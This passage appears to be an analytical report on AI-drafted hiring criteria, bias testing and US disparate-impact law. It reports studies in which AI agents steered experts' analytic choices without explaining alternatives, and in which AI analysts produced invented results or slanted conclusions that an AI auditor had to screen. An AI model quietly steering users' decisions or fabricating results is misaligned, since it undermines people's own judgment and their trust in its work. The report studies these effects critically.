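There is still a good argument for using the agent. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI, and 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Those percentages represent six analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. The groups may not be comparable, because the 11 had chosen to work without AI, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 新智元. Even so, an employer that banned agents from this kind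 of work might well avoid the AI's influence on analysts' choices but get more errors in their analyses.

### From farm yields to criteria for people

The experiment included no protected groups and did not test discrimination, so applying it to facially neutral criteria is an inference. It is a fairly small one, because a neutral rule acquires its disparate impact through choices about what to measure, whom to include and how to weight them, such as the choice to predict cost instead of illness in Obermeyer's hospital study.

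Take the first row of the table, and suppose an employer has 100 salesmen and 100 saleswomen who are equally productive per hour. Twenty of the men and 50 of the women work part-time. If the rule promotes on annual sales, and half of the full-timers but none of the part-timers reach the bar, the result is:

men: 40 of 100 pass = 40%

women: 25 of 100 pass = 25%

impact ratio = 25 ÷ 40 = 0.63

If the rule uses sales per hour instead, and half of each group reaches the bar, the ratio is 1. Both measures sound sensible. A manager who accepted whichever the agent argued for would let the agent decide whether the rule passes the four-fifths test, and would probably remember the choice as her own.

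Cornelißen points out that a review that looks only for errors won't find such a choice, because it isn't an error. That makes it harder to catch than the flaws in Zhang and Coston's risk models, where the AI sometimes named a problem in its response but didn't address it in its code.

### Screening résumés with a biased assistant

The closest experiment that did involve race tested how people choose candidates rather than criteria. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, University of Washington, 2025), 528 online participants chose whom to interview for 16 high- and low-status occupations. They picked three candidates from each list of five. Each list had two white men and two Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all equally qualified, plus an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled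 race.

The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured either group, participants favoured the same group, up to 90% of the time when the recommendations were most biased. Some followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

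These participants could see signs of race in the résumés and a lopsided list of recommendations beside them, whereas a reviewer reading a degree requirement sees neither. But the participants had little reason to resist the recommendations, since the favoured candidates were as good as the others and each person saw only a few lists. An employer with a year of decisions on file could spot the pattern more easily.

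Testing participants beforehand for unconscious associations between race and status helped a little, making them 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

### Whether experience helps

In the farming experiment, the agent's influence did not reliably vary with analysts' experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI, according to IT之家. With only 50 analysts, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so this is weak evidence that experience has no effect.

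Older research on professionals suggests the same. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave property listings with manipulated asking prices to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as strongly as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, but most of the agents denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment. In a separate study of 50 professionals who read mammograms, the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

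Experience may do more against outright errors. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring assessment from a large US company. People who delegated more finished more of the task but also produced more invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and as a result they finished less of the task. Their checking is encouraging for the quality of review, if reviewers have time for it.

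In both studies the expertise was in data analysis. To notice a discriminatory criterion, a reviewer may need a different kind of expertise, such as knowing that saleswomen at the company work part-time more often than salesmen.

### Passing a method check

An organisation could have a second AI system check the first. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tried this on a large scale in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, using four models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each analyst received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made every other choice itself, such as which records to drop and which variables to adjust for.

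One of the datasets comes from an earlier project in which 29 teams of human researchers examined whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. All the teams used the same data, but 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

The researchers used five versions of the prompt. They described the hypothesis neutrally in the first, as implausible in the second and as plausible in the third. In the fourth, they asked the AI to look for supporting analyses within conventional practice, and in the fifth, they openly encouraged it to try analyses until one supported the hypothesis. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full record of each run and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong quantity or other serious faults.

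The auditor rejected 23% of the runs with the neutral prompt and 57% of those with the most slanted one. Among the 3,303 runs that passed, the choice of prompt and model still affected the conclusions, and in one dataset the estimated effect was positive in some runs and negative in others. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most slanted prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

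Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing prior beliefs and found a stronger effect. Across four fields, including public health and political science, the agents reported different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. The models in the study by Bertran and colleagues date from 2025, and newer ones may produce fewer invalid analyses, but that wouldn't determine which valid analysis an employer gets.

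A clean audit shows that an analysis is competent but doesn't show that its choices were neutral. This matters for validity studies, because an employer that wants to keep a degree requirement can now have an agent test it many times. Suppose one in five defensible analyses would find that graduates perform better. If the analyses were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one such finding 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An auditor who saw only that analysis could pass it on its merits.

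### Committing first and comparing drafts

People often reply that review would work if experts chose their criteria before seeing the AI's draft. The farming experiment gives this some support. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, where the first figure or proposal in a discussion tends to pull later judgments towards it. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first.

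However, when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. The disagreement had an estimated effect of 53 percentage points, which implies that about 7% would have switched if the agent had agreed. Some of them may have heard a good argument and sensibly changed their minds. The experiments also didn't test a written list of criteria, with reasons, that a colleague has on file, which is a much stronger commitment than a preference mentioned halfway through a chat.

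Experts who commit to their choices first may direct the AI as well as keep their own judgment steady. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examined how the framing of a medical question affects an agent's analysis of the same data. In a follow-up with one model, GLM-5.2, the prompt also stated which effect to estimate, and a further version specified which measurements came after the exposure. The paper concludes that framing may matter less when users know the right analysis and tell the agent to use it. Zhang and Coston's results with exact instructions are consistent with this.

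But people can commit only to choices they know they are making. In 39% of the decisions in the farming experiment, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Experts without any help from AI can also commit to criteria that discriminate just as badly, as Duke Power's managers did with the diploma rule.

Asking for several drafts has a different weakness. If an agent makes the same set of choices in 91% of runs, three separate drafts will all make that set about 75% of the time (0.91³). A reviewer could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. This can also happen across organisations, and IT之家 reports the researchers' concern that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus.

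Drafts would differ more if they came from different models, or from prompts that asked for opposing cases. Turner suggests a standing instruction for the agent to list its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Bertran and colleagues want AI-generated analyses published with their prompts and the full range of results. These ideas are reasonable and might help, because the agent in the farming experiment rarely explained the case for the other option. No experiment appears to have measured whether reviewers choose differently when they see rival drafts.

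If the manager saw rival drafts of the promotion rule, she would at least learn that annual and hourly sales are both possible measures. But somebody would have to apply both rules to the staff records to find that 25% of the women pass under one and 50% under the other.

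## Testing a draft rule before it is used

An employer can test most draft rules on records of real people before using the rules to reject anyone. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the work is finding suitable records and deciding what to change if a rule fails.

### Three requirements that pass one at a time

Suppose a language model drafts three requirements for a depot supervisor: a driving licence, no employment gap longer than six months, and a reference from a previous manager. In group A, 90% of people meet each requirement, compared with 80% in group B. The impact ratio for each requirement is 0.89, so a reviewer who checked the requirements one by one would approve all three.

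But applicants have to meet all three. If the requirements are independent, meaning that people who meet one are no more likely than others to meet the next, the results are:

group A: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% pass

group B: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% pass

impact ratio = 51.2 ÷ 72.9 = 0.70

Each line passes the four-fifths test and the whole rule fails it. Removing requirements shows how much they contribute:

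| Requirements left | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 72.9% | 51.2% | 0.70 |
| Two | 81.0% | 64.0% | 0.79 |
| One | 90.0% | 80.0% | 0.89 |

The employer would have to drop two of the three requirements to get above 0.8. Any two would do, because all three have the same pass rates.

Real requirements are seldom independent. If the same people fail all three, the ratio for the whole rule stays at 0.89. If nobody fails more than one, 70% of group A and 40% of group B pass, and the ratio is 0.57. The tester can't tell which case applies from separate published figures on licences and employment gaps, and so needs records showing which requirements each person meets.

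Overlap between requirements can also hide their effect. People who have recently moved to a country may have neither a local licence nor a local reference. If those two requirements exclude exactly the same people and the third is independent, the ratio is 0.79. It stays at 0.79 if the employer removes only the licence or only the reference. Someone who removed one requirement at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both raises the ratio to 0.89. Trying every combination is safer. Three requirements give seven versions of the rule and ten give 1,023, which a computer can check in seconds.

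The EEOC's 1978 guidelines also start with the whole selection process and turn to its parts if the whole has an adverse impact. If it doesn't, the agencies usually don't expect the employer to examine each part. They make an exception for procedures that courts have generally found unrelated to similar jobs, such as height requirements. An employer testing a draft has good reason to examine the parts anyway, because it loses nothing by deleting an unnecessary one at that stage.

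A full test of a draft has six steps:

1. Turn the rule into a program that passes or fails each record.
2. Run it on a suitable population and calculate the impact ratio of the whole rule.
3. Remove the requirements one by one and in combination.
4. Check whether any feature the rule uses reveals membership of a protected group.
5. Look for another rule that does the job about as well with a smaller gap.
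6. Repeat the test on many drafts from the same model.

### Whose records to use

Testing a draft rule on past applicants can hide its disparate impact, because the last job advertisement influenced who applied. If that advertisement also asked for a driving licence, many people without one never applied. Perhaps 98% of past applicants from group A and 96% from group B have a licence. The ratio is then 0.98, and the requirement looks harmless even though it has already deterred many of the people it excludes.

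Survey data on the working population avoid this problem but include many people who would never want the job. Running the rule on both is useful because a much lower ratio in the survey data suggests that the old requirement may have deterred people from applying. The employer could check by leaving the requirement out of one advertisement and counting who applies.

Small samples are less of a problem when testing a draft rule than when testing one already in use. With pass rates of 72.9% and 51.2%, the usual test needs about 39 applicants in each group to find the gap statistically significant, and a depot that hires one supervisor a year may take a long time to get that many. But a draft rule can be run on anyone's records, including those of several years of applicants for similar jobs. When an employer's own numbers are too small, the guidelines also allow evidence of how the same procedure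 worked elsewhere in similar circumstances.

Missing information about race is harder to overcome. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how US lenders test for discrimination. Lenders are wary of asking customers their race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses. A white paper from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had indicated that they could.

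Estimates like these make groups look more alike than they are. If a tester correctly guessed the group of 90% of the depot's applicants, and the two groups were equally large, the guessed groups would have pass rates of 70.7% and 53.4%, and the ratio would appear to be 0.75 instead of 0.70. A rule that falls just short of the threshold could pass the test because of this error alone.

Under the guidelines, if an employer has not kept the required records and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer that the employer's selection process has an adverse impact.

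### Testing for proxies

Some features matter because they reveal who belongs to a group. According to Black and colleagues, many lenders sort features into red, yellow, and green lists. Red features are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear link to creditworthiness. But regulators have never said how strong a link to race or sex makes a feature red.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't*, which Nirek Sharma of the online lending company Upstart wrote in November 2026, proposes a consistent way to decide. It defines proxy capacity as the extent to which someone could work out a protected characteristic from a feature. Sharma measures this at the feature's most revealing value instead of averaging over all of them. The test has three steps:

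1. Divide the feature into regions. Each country of birth could be a region, for example, or each tenth of the income range.
2. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region, and take the highest share.
3. Call the feature a proxy if that share reaches a threshold, T.

The threshold depends on the size of the group:

T = B × π ÷ (1 − π + B × π)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population. B, the strength of evidence required, is how many times more common a region must be among the group's members than among everyone else. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for a fifth, and 37% for 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be far too lenient for the smallest group, because a region would have to be 614 times more common among its members before the test flagged it.

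Measures that average over a whole feature can miss a part of it that reveals group membership. In one of Sharma's simulations, members of a group were concentrated in a narrow band of a feature. They made up 86% of the people in the most revealing region, but the correlation between the feature and group membership was only 0.02.

On a well-known set of US income data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. A scoring function could use those same values to get past the Glasgow researchers' test for sex bias. A common average measure did badly on the same data, rating "United States" as more informative than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" about whether someone was Asian or Pacific Islander.

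Lenders usually delete a proxy once they find it, and lose the predictive information it carried. Sharma suggests adjusting the feature instead. A lender worried that length of credit history reveals age could cap it, so that it no longer identifies the oldest borrowers but still separates new borrowers from established ones. The general method trains a second model to calculate a correction for each person from the other features. The training penalises both the protected group's highest share in any region and the size of the correction. Only the training requires data on who belongs to the group.

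On simulated data, the adjustment cut the highest share by 35% to 72%, and every proxy then passed the test. Where the original feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy the lender would have lost by deleting the feature. The results on real data are less impressive. In Californian census records, lack of a high school diploma counted as a proxy for the category "some other race" only after Sharma lowered B to 3.

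The test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal a group only in combination. It understates the problem when race is estimated, and it fails if the estimate relies on the feature under test, such as a postcode. Sharma leaves open whether the adjustment is lawful. Upstart paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The test's most important limit for a draft job requirement is that it checks for disparate treatment, and a rule can easily pass it while having a large disparate impact. Lacking a licence is twice as common in group B as in group A, so learning that someone lacks one only doubles the odds that they are in group B. Lacking a bachelor's degree is only about 1.15 times as common among Black adults as among white adults, yet a degree requirement fails the four-fifths test. One person's lack of a degree is very weak evidence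 of their race, but the small difference adds up over thousands of applicants.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, found that reversing decisions that depended on protected characteristics or close proxies raised the impact ratio but did not bring it to parity, because ordinary qualifications were also correlated with group membership.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

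Deleting a requirement is the simplest way to reduce a gap, and lenders do something similar as standard practice. Black and colleagues interviewed lenders' staff and advisers, most of whom described "drop-one" analysis, in which a lender removes one input from a model, retrains the model and compares the results. This method has the same weakness as removing the depot's requirements one at a time. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

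Rewriting a rule can work better than deleting part of it. If the depot accepted anyone who met at least two of its three requirements, 97.2% of group A and 89.6% of group B would pass. The ratio would be 0.92, higher than for any version in the table. More candidates would remain, so the depot would need another way to choose among them, such as a work-sample test, and would have to check that too.

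The 1978 guidelines also advise employers not to select people on skills that new staff normally pick up in a brief orientation, if doing so has an adverse impact. If a language model lists a particular stock-control program as essential, the draft rule may require something a supervisor could learn on the first morning.

The search is more promising for statistical models, because many models can be about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Two models might each misjudge 200 of 1,000 applicants, but one spreads its mistakes evenly while the other mostly rejects group B applicants who would have done well. An employer that trained only one model would not know which kind it had.

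In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained models thousands of times on public data about income, employment and mortgages, changing only random details such as which records each model learned from. The difference in selection rates between white and non-white people often varied by about 20 percentage points between the most and least discriminatory versions, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than five points.

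Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) found smaller gains in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They trained models in batches of up to 100, picked the model with the smallest gap on one set of people, and measured its gap again on another set. On the income data, this narrowed the gap by 4.5 points for decision trees and by one point or less for random forests, which combine many trees. The forests also performed slightly better. On German credit data, where the gap was already small, the search produced no significant improvement.

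Hays and colleagues compared the extremes among thousands of models trained on small samples, while Laufer and colleagues compared the chosen model with an average one. A firm that searches should probably expect results closer to the smaller gains.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that less discriminatory alternatives exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact. That may be right, but a simple search won't always find one that makes a noticeable difference, so it may help to widen the search first. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different families of model before trying variations within one family. For a list of job requirements, this would mean comparing the list with a skills test before deciding whether the longest allowed employment gap should be six months or nine.

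### How far the search can go

A firm might object that it can't reduce the gap without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this has to be true. They measure a rule's usefulness as:

U = share of suitable people it accepts − λ × share of unsuitable people it accepts

Here λ is the relative cost of accepting unsuitable people. If suitable people are more common in group 1 than in group 2, a perfect rule must select more of group 1. A less useful rule need not. Some rule with no gap at all is at least as useful as the current one whenever the current rule's U is no higher than:

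U* = 1 − min(n₁ ÷ n₊, λ × n₂ ÷ n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

The two groups contain n₁ and n₂ people, of whom shares b₁ and b₂ are suitable. Across both groups, n₊ people are suitable and n₋ are not.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 60% of the first and 40% of the second are suitable, and λ is 1. Then U* is 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. A rule that accepted 90% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable ones would reach that level. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the limit applies only to rules of very high, often unrealistic accuracy, so it is a poor defence for most firms. But the formula shows only that a better rule is possible for someone who already knows who is suitable, and an employer using the information on an application form may not be able to find one.

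Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the rule with the smallest possible gap is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. They show, however, that a firm with full information about the population could efficiently find a rule very close to the best one. The difficulty therefore excuses a firm only for missing a very small improvement.

A tester may choose a rule that looks good only on the records used to test it. For example, a program could be written to accept only the people who succeeded in one dataset and everyone in a second. It would be perfectly accurate on the first and have no gap in acceptance rates between groups on the second, but it would be useless for judging anyone else. To avoid milder versions of this problem, the tester should set aside some records and use them only for the final check.

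Luck also affects searches done in good faith. With one type of random forest, the model with the smallest gap on the first set of people also had the smallest gap on the second only 37% of the time for the income data and about 1% for the credit data. Laufer and colleagues therefore doubt that firms should be punished for rejecting a model that later turned out to be less discriminatory.

### When to stop

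A firm could always train one more model, and critics of the duty to search complain that it has no natural end. Hays and colleagues offer a rule for stopping. It puts a ceiling on the expected benefit of the next model:

expected reduction in the gap ≤ u × pₜ

pₜ = 1 − ((t − 1) ÷ α + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))

In this formula, u is the smallest gap found so far, t is the number of models trained, and α is the accepted chance that the ceiling is wrong. The probability that the next model beats the best one so far is at most pₜ, and the next model can't reduce the gap by more than u. The firm stops when the ceiling falls below the cost of training a model divided by the value the firm places on reducing the gap by one unit. The firm can check the ceiling after every model without weakening the guarantee.

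If the smallest gap so far is ten percentage points and α is 5%, the expected reduction from training one more model is at most 1.1 points after 61 models and 0.1 points after 1,001. The actual reduction is usually much smaller. In the experiments, another model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in some cases after fewer than ten. A firm that follows the rule therefore tends to train more models than it needs, typically by a few tens. This didn't matter in the experiments because each small model cost only about $0.00004, but a large lender's models would cost far more.

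A firm's decision to stop training models also gives an upper limit on its training costs relative to the value it places on a smaller gap. A regulator could use this limit to question a lender that trained five models and declared its search complete.

In lending, computing costs are seldom the main argument against fairer models. Black and colleagues describe fair lending teams that recommend fairer models to managers, who are free to ignore the advice. Some model builders reject any alternative that predicts even slightly less well. This seems inconsistent, as one interviewee pointed out, because the same firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it.

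Outsiders can do little to force a better search. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model or much of its training data, which applicants don't have. Fagan accepts that firms may be best placed to evaluate their own algorithms but finds it hard to imagine how they could be motivated or trusted to run a costly search against their own interests.

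### Whether adjusting the rule is itself discrimination

Choosing the rule with the smaller gap requires knowing how large each gap is. Many lenders fear that using group data to build a model would itself be disparate treatment, so they keep that data from their model builders. A separate team runs the tests, and in some firms the builders may not see the results. One engineer described teams that were told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it.

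Another lender gives its model builders an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they may use it. A lawyer there explained that someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information. Such limits also reduce the chance of finding a fairer model, since the search depends on trying many versions.

The search can be defended on the grounds that the finished rule treats everyone alike and that, unlike the firefighters in *Ricci*, nobody has yet earned a place under the old rule. But a drafter who keeps rewriting a rule until it produces a chosen racial balance has arguably let race determine its content, even if the wording stays neutral. Fagan notes that using neutral criteria to pursue racial diversity has been challenged since the Supreme Court's 2023 admissions decision.

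The objection is strong against that kind of tuning but weak against dropping a requirement that nobody can justify. If long employment gaps don't make people worse supervisors, the depot should drop that requirement even if both groups meet it equally often, since the group figures only brought it to the employer's attention. An employer can more easily show later that its changes were job-related if it writes down the reason for each one and decides, before seeing the results by group, how much performance it would give up.

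### Testing many drafts

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, as GPT-4o did when it wrote credit-scoring functions for the Glasgow researchers, so a draft that shows no disparate impact is only weak evidence that the next one will show none.

To measure the pattern, a tester can send the same prompt many times and run every draft on the same records. Suppose 100 drafts for the depot job produce these results:

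| Requirements in the draft | Drafts | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 0.89 |
| Two | 25 | 0.79 |
| Three | 15 | 0.70 |

Forty of the 100 drafts fail, even though the average ratio of 0.84 looks acceptable. The tester should therefore report the failure rate as well as the average, and count how often each requirement appears.

An employer that plans to use one draft for years can test that draft and ignore the others. A company that sells drafting software needs to test many, because each customer gets a new draft and four in ten would get one that fails. Detecting rare requirements takes a large sample. If a model adds a harmful requirement to 5% of its drafts, the tester needs 59 drafts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a requirement never appears in 100 drafts, its true rate is probably below 3%.

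The tester should also vary the prompt, because users will word their requests differently. They should run the same test on requirements that people wrote for the same job. Without that comparison, they can't tell from a 40% failure rate whether the model made things better or worse. They could also run Kitahara and Yamaguchi's four-step audit of job advertisements on each draft to catch wording that the pass-or-fail test misses.

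Because drafts vary, employers could also choose the one with the smallest gap among those that meet the needs of the job. Hays and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could help people choose the best of many randomly sampled prompts for a language model, and it should work for drafts too. The rule requires each draft to be an independent draw from the same process, so an employer that rewrote the prompt after every disappointing result would lose the guarantee. No study appears to have tried this with job requirements.

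### When many employers share one source

Averaging results across employers can hide failures, just as averaging across drafts can. The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

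The games measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants who played like the employees. Applicants it didn't recommend were unlikely to be considered further.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, and earlier research by pymetrics had also found no gap large enough to fail the four-fifths test. But an employer fills one job at a time, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis for each position with enough data. They counted an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the false positives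 expected from hundreds of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio with all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Number of those applications | 39,986 | 115,317 |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

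In overall rates, positions that favour a group cancel out those that disadvantage it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but whose overall rates for men and women could be equal. In the pymetrics data, even grouping the positions by type of occupation hid most of the problem.

The true figures are probably higher, because about 60% of applicants had not given their race, and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had. The study can't show that any of the models broke the law, because it has no data on how well the applicants would have done the jobs or whether a less discriminatory model was available. The results are still troubling, because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it.

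The same people also tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. At least 42 models served more than one employer, and anyone rejected by such a model at one company would get the same result at the others using it. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Repeated rejections there were no more common than expected by chance.

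The rejected applicants were suitable for some jobs. When pymetrics ran 939 of its applicants through 495 models, each got at least 52 recommendations. But in a simulation where people applied to a more realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

None of these criteria came from a language model, and games may behave differently from written requirements. But written requirements could produce even more uniform results if many employers ask the same few models what a supervisor needs and use the answers unchanged. Suppose ten depots each exclude 48.8% of group B and 27.1% of group A. If their rules are unrelated, fewer than one person in 1,000 from either group fails at all ten. If all ten use the same three requirements, the number who fail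 at all ten rises to 488 in 1,000 from group B and 271 in 1,000 from group A. Each depot's impact ratio is 0.70 in both cases, so no depot could detect the difference by testing only its own rule.

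## Which laws reach a criterion written by AI

An employer that adopts a discriminatory requirement is responsible for it under ordinary discrimination law, whether a manager, a consultant or a language model wrote it. Newer laws about AI in hiring mostly cover tools that assess people, not tools that only draft job advertisements.

The older laws therefore matter most for AI-drafted criteria, but US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact provisions. Agencies can drop cases and repeal their own regulations, but they can't repeal a statute or stop workers from suing under it.

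### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts". It directed agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, including those under Title VII. The EEOC had already withdrawn its guide to software and AI in hiring, *Select Issues*, that January, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026).

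Several departments then changed their regulations under Title VI, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Justice Department repealed its disparate impact provisions in December 2025, and the Transportation Department did the same in June 2026. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said his department would take no action on disparate impact, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

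The Education Department also rescinded its disparate impact rule in July, effective immediately and without public comment, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Officials had used the rule mainly to examine school discipline, because schools suspend and expel Black students more often. In August, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, abandoned disparate impact cases. It argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

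The EEOC has retreated in stages. In June 2026 it adopted an enforcement plan that follows the president's order, K-12 Dive reports. In July it moved to end the yearly reports on workforce demographics that tens of thousands of private employers have had to file for 60 years (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). It also sent a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, to the White House for review.

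The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed its disparate impact rules for lenders, and fair housing groups sued over the changes in May 2026. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its own disparate impact regulations.

### What the agencies can't repeal

The effect of these changes depends on whether the ban on disparate impact comes from a statute or only from an agency's regulation.

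| Area | What federal agencies have done | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The EEOC adopted a plan to stop pursuing disparate impact and proposed withdrawing its guidelines | The text of Title VII and workers' right to sue |
| Federally funded transport and schools | Both departments repealed their disparate impact rules | Title VI's ban on intentional discrimination, and state law |
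| Housing | The housing department proposed removing its rule | A 2015 Supreme Court ruling that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact |
| Lending | The consumer bureau changed its rule and faces a lawsuit | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact |

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still bring employment claims and courts must still follow Supreme Court precedent, as SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* explains. A worker must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can then sue without its support.

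Title VI offers much less protection than Title VII. Congress never added disparate impact to it, and in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue to enforce an agency's disparate impact regulations. Only the agencies could enforce them, as the Federal Transit Administration did when it withheld BART's $70 million. If a city now adopts an AI-drafted rule that cuts bus routes with few riders, those who can't prove intentional discrimination have little recourse under Title VI. An applicant rejected under an AI-drafted degree requirement can still sue under Title VII.

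Private lawsuits are an imperfect substitute for a public agency, even in employment. A rejected applicant usually knows only about her own rejection, while the EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation. Withdrawing the 1978 guidelines would also leave employers without a shared manual for validity studies, although courts could still compare selection rates.

Independently of Title VII, the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the criteria are job-related and necessary. An applicant whose illness caused a long employment gap could use that provision to challenge a rule that penalises gaps.

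### The dispute over the doctrine

The fullest statement of the critics' case is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that Justice Department lawyers wrote for the EEOC. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly every job requirement excludes more of one group than of another, so nearly every employer risks a claim.
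2. Defending a requirement is expensive, so employers have a reason to watch their results by race and adjust their rules until the numbers look balanced.
3. An employer that changes a neutral rule to alter the racial balance intentionally discriminates against the people who lose out.
4. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, so the government can't pressure employers into doing it either.

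Their main example is New Haven's decision to discard its firefighter exam. They also point out that the 1978 guidelines list 34 "essential" items that an employer must document when it uses job performance data to validate a test.

The Office of Legal Counsel doesn't conclude that the 1991 statute is void. It proposes to read the statute as a way of detecting practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory, with three limits:

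- **Justification:** an employer need only show that a requirement is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Common requirements, such as background checks, aptitude tests and high school graduation, are presumed to be job-related.
- **Cause:** the worker has to show, from the first complaint onwards, that the particular requirement caused the gap.
- **Alternatives:** the worker has to prove that another rule would cause less disparity and work equally well, taking its cost into account.

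These limits would protect most criteria a language model is likely to suggest. The depot manager, for example, could probably give a plausible reason for each of the three supervisor requirements. A worker could propose accepting anyone who met two of them, but if the depot then had to pay for a work-sample test, the alternative would arguably not be equally effective.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, which Duke Power lost despite findings that it had no racial purpose. The Justice Department lawyers reply that the company's history of segregation and the timing of its tests pointed to a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Court didn't base its decision on hidden intent.

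Defenders of the doctrine reject the executive order's claim that it creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The Justice Department repeated that phrase when it announced the opinion. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* fairly describes the law when it answers that a statistical gap only begins a case, because the employer can still justify the policy behind it.

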